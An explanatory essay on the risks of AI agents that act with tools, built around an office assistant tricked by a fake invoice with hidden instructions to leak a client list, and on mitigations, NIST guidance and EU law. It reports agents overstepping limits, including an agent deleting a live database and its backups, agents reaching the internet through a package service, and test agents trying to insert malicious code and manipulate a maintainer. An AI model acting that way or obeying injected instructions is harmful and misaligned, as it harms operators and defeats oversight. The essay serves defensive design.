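Gwern argues that people won't be content with AI systems that only advise, even if those systems are safer. One reason is that the better the system gets, the more a company saves by removing the person who checks its work. If a system takes nine minutes to draft a decision and a person takes one minute to check it, the check takes a tenth of the time. If a faster system drafts the decision in six seconds, the check takes more than nine-tenths. People may also start to make the results worse. In chess games between human-computer teams, the humans at first improved the computers' play, but from around 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes.

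Gwern also argues that systems able to act learn and reason better, because they can choose what to look up, which experiment to try and how long to think. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so in principle it can do at least as well as an adviser. This assumes that the agent learns to recognize when acting doesn't help. The same kind of assumption weakened Lin and Xu's proof about code.

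Events have supported the economic argument. When NIST launched its work on agent standards in February 2026, it noted in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that agents could already work for hours, manage email and calendars, and shop. In Stein's survey, action tools' share of downloads had more than doubled in 15 months.

The argument about learning also has support, since models answer more questions correctly when they can search and run code. But a system that only gives advice could use those tools too. A chatbot can read 50 web pages and still leave the user to send any emails. Gwern counts choosing what to read as an action, so his argument is much stronger for tools that help a system perceive and reason than for tools that change things.

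Karnofsky was right that advice alone would be very useful. In OpenAI's records from June 2026, most ChatGPT turns still called no tool. Choosing an action and carrying it out have also stayed separate steps, because a harness can show a call to a person instead of running it. His view that an adviser would have no reason to mislead anyone has held up less well. Google Maps displays its scores by a fixed rule, but training a language model on people's judgements, as with WebGPT, can reward it for being convincing even when it is wrong.

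### An assistant that pays the bills

Most developers of agents choose something between these extremes and let the system act within limits. Suppose a small company gives its office assistant a mailbox and a way to pay suppliers. An attacker emails the assistant a fake invoice for £4,000, with hidden instructions to send back the company's client list. Even if the model falls for both, the company can prevent or reduce the damage in several ways.

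**Narrow tools.** A general `send_payment` tool would accept any account number. A `pay_invoice` tool could look up the account in a list of approved suppliers, so the payment to the attacker would fail. An email tool limited to suppliers on file couldn't send the client list directly to the attacker. But someone has to add each new supplier, and the assistant can't handle requests the developer didn't foresee.

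**Minimal permissions.** The quickest way to set up the assistant is to give it the office manager's password, but then it can do anything the manager can, which may include changing salaries. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn in NIST's *Back to the Future* that this practice has become common. A separate account that can only pay approved suppliers is safer, though it takes work to set up and maintain. It's also hard to know which permissions an agent will need when nobody can fully predict its actions. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks how to choose minimal permissions in that situation but doesn't give an answer.

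**Expiring permissions.** Programs often log in with a token, a string of characters that they present instead of a password. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires. A thief who copies a 90-day token at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Some newer systems also make the sender prove that it holds a secret key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. But an assistant with short-lived tokens has to keep renewing them, and an overnight job may stop if renewal requires a person. Expiry also doesn't stop the assistant from paying a fake invoice, because it would do so with a valid token.

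**Isolation.** The assistant could open attachments and run code in a container that has no internet connection, bank access or client list. Malicious code in an attachment would have little to steal and no easy way to send it out. But an assistant that pays bills must eventually contact the bank, so the company can isolate only part of the assistant's work. Each connection may also be a way out. OpenAI's agents, for example, got onto the internet through a service for installing software.

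**Reversible actions.** The company could hold each payment for 24 hours and move deleted emails to a folder that the assistant can't empty. This gives people time to correct a mistake, but only if someone checks. The hold also delays payments to suppliers by a day. Neither safeguard can recover a client list that the attacker has already received. The assistant must not have permission to remove the safeguards. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May an agent deleted a live database and its backups at PocketOS, a software company for automotive businesses. PocketOS's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

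**Spending limits.** A limit of £500 per payment would block the £4,000 invoice but allow eight fake invoices for £500 each. A limit of £1,000 a day would also cap the daily total, but the company could still lose £7,000 if someone checks the account only once a week. Checking twice as often would reduce this possible loss as much as halving the daily limit. Any limit also delays some real bills, such as one for £1,200. It's best for the bank to enforce the limit, so that it works even if the harness is faulty.

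### How carefully do people approve requests?

The company could also have the assistant ask for approval before every payment and email. An attentive person may catch a problem that no rule covers, such as an invoice for work that nobody ordered. But reading every request takes attention, and people may stop doing it.

An agent that asks for permission too often may train its user to click "allow" without thinking. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this to an attack in which criminals who have someone's password send login requests to that person's phone until they approve one.

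Anthropic's records of Claude Code, described earlier, show that people give up step-by-step approval as they gain experience, but not how carefully they read the requests they do approve. An employer could test this by occasionally having the assistant request a payment to a nonexistent supplier and counting how many employees approve it.

Asking a person to approve only important actions would save them a lot of time. If each approval takes ten seconds, approving 1,000 calls takes almost three hours. Approving only the calls that appear irreversible, about 0.8% in Anthropic's sample, takes 80 seconds. The saving would be smaller for our assistant, because most of its job is sending emails and money. The harness would also have to identify which calls are irreversible.

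The user can also approve a whole plan, such as paying 12 named invoices that total £3,150. The harness then requests approval again only if the assistant departs from the plan. The fake invoice would trigger a new request if it arrived after the user had approved the plan. But if it was already on the list, the user might miss it among the others. The harness should also show the account and amount from the call itself, because the model's summary could leave out the detail that matters, as Armstrong feared.

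MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports that US officials disagreed about human approval at a conference in October 2026. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a person must always be involved. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that his department had enough staff for this, and preferred restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. Rojas's approach seems more practical for routine work, but having a person approve a large payment to a new supplier is worth the few seconds it takes.

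### How much usefulness do limits cost?

Comparing test scores with and without tools shows roughly how much ability a system loses under the strictest limits. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, scored about eight points higher on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. A company that removed only the action tools would keep most of this benefit, because search and code are enough to answer questions. But the system could no longer do tasks that require acting, such as paying an invoice.

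Limits on the number of steps matter more for long tasks. Suppose a developer lets an agent take ten steps before a person intervenes, a common limit in the survey by Pan and colleagues. If each tool call counted as a step, a person would have to intervene about 14 times during GPT-5.5's average task in OSWorld 2.0, and 48 times during Claude Opus 4.8's. These interruptions could use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

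### Why a browser defeats a list of permissions

Suppose the company restricts `pay_invoice` to approved suppliers, then adds a browser so that the assistant can download invoices from suppliers' websites. If the browser is logged in to the company's bank, the assistant can transfer money to anyone through the bank's website, because the restriction applies only to `pay_invoice`.

A code tool creates the same problem. Even if the company has restricted the email tool, a program with internet access can send the client list to an attacker's website with one line of code.

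Checking tools one at a time also misses what they can do together. Most combinations are harmless, but a single bad one is enough to cause harm. Ten tools can be combined in 45 pairs, or in 1,013 ways if larger groups are included, and each further tool roughly doubles the number of combinations.

When an assistant has a general-purpose tool, the company therefore has to limit what the tool can reach. It can keep the browser logged out of the bank, allow connections only to certain websites and have the bank restrict the assistant's account. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal recommended at the same conference that agencies put controls outside the model and divide work among agents with different privileges. For example, one agent could read emails from strangers and another could make payments, but this works only if the first can't pass an attacker's instructions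 to the second. Fortinet sells security products, so Fernandez has a commercial interest in this advice, but it fits the way prompt injection works.

Even a list of permitted websites leaves gaps, because one site can have many uses. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In ten of the runs (about 8%), agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In one, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and in another, an agent tried to manipulate a project maintainer into giving approval. The agents already had the access they needed, so they didn't have to escape from their sandbox. This was a test of hacking skills, so the rate for office work is probably much lower.

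Wide access also makes an agent harder to stop. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a concern from a NIST workshop that disconnecting one computer may not be enough if an agent can use several connected services. To stop our assistant, the company would also have to cancel the assistant's access to the mailbox and the bank. If the assistant uses the office manager's password, cancelling that access locks out the manager too.

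### Giving agents their own identity

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The initiative supports industry standards, open protocols and research on how agents can prove their identity (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). Its guidelines are voluntary.

An agent with its own identity leaves clearer records. If the assistant logs in as the office manager, the bank's records show that the manager paid the fake invoice. If it has its own account linked to hers, the records show that her assistant paid it, and the bank can set lower limits for the assistant or cancel its access without cancelling hers.

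*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published by NIST in October, sets out ten principles for such systems. Each agent should be distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever started it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to cancel. People should get involved when the stakes are higher, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. Biometric Update summarises the principles in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

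The principles also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it tries to do. This matters in the fake invoice case, where an outsider tricks a program into misusing permissions it legitimately holds, a problem security engineers call a "confused deputy". If the payment service checks every account against the list of approved suppliers, it will block the payment even if the model accepts the invoice as genuine.

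NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully satisfy all ten principles, and plans to publish a practical guide with example systems. OAuth, a widely used standard, already lets a person give one program limited access to another without sharing a password, and an extension to it can narrow that access to a specific action, such as one payment. In September, NIST also finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse (NIST, 2026).

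Agents that belong to customers are harder to identify. A shop can't control a customer's agent, and if the agent logs in with the customer's password, the shop may not be able to tell the two apart. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that NIST's identity project doesn't cover agents from untrusted outside sources, though it may later. For now, the project may do more to help a company control its own agents than to protect it from other people's.

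On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents with little supervision. It may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Its ten voluntary practices cover prevention, detection and recovery. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they include minimal permissions, computers used for one job and then discarded, and a short list of permitted network connections. The agencies also advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often.

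The document covers "control incidents", in which an agent breaks its operator's rules without anyone telling it to. A payment caused by a hidden instruction wouldn't qualify, because an attacker directed it. A count based on the agencies' definition would therefore miss many cases that permissions can prevent. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the advice leaves victims dangerously exposed.

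### What EU law says about tools

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also place a model in the category if it decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

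The European Commission considers access to tools when it decides which legal duties apply to an AI model. Point (e) of Annex XIII in the EU AI Act covers evaluations of a model's capabilities, including "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". In its guidance on agents, the Commission states that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Two models trained with the same amount of computation could therefore have different legal duties because of their tools.

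This provision doesn't forbid any tool or limit what a tool may do. It is also awkward to apply, because a model has no tools until someone connects them, and point (e) doesn't specify which tools to count. The Commission could count the tools in the provider's own products, the ones customers usually add, or everything the model could use through MCP. The total could range from a handful to hundreds of thousands.

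The decision also affects which parts of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* matter to a provider. According to the European Commission, the code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. A model's access to tools can therefore help determine whether its provider needs that chapter.

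Other rules in the Act depend on what a system is for. An assistant that pays suppliers is probably subject to few extra requirements, but one that screens job applicants could count as "high-risk". The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment taking effect that month had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Commission's guidance gives the original start date of 2 August 2026.
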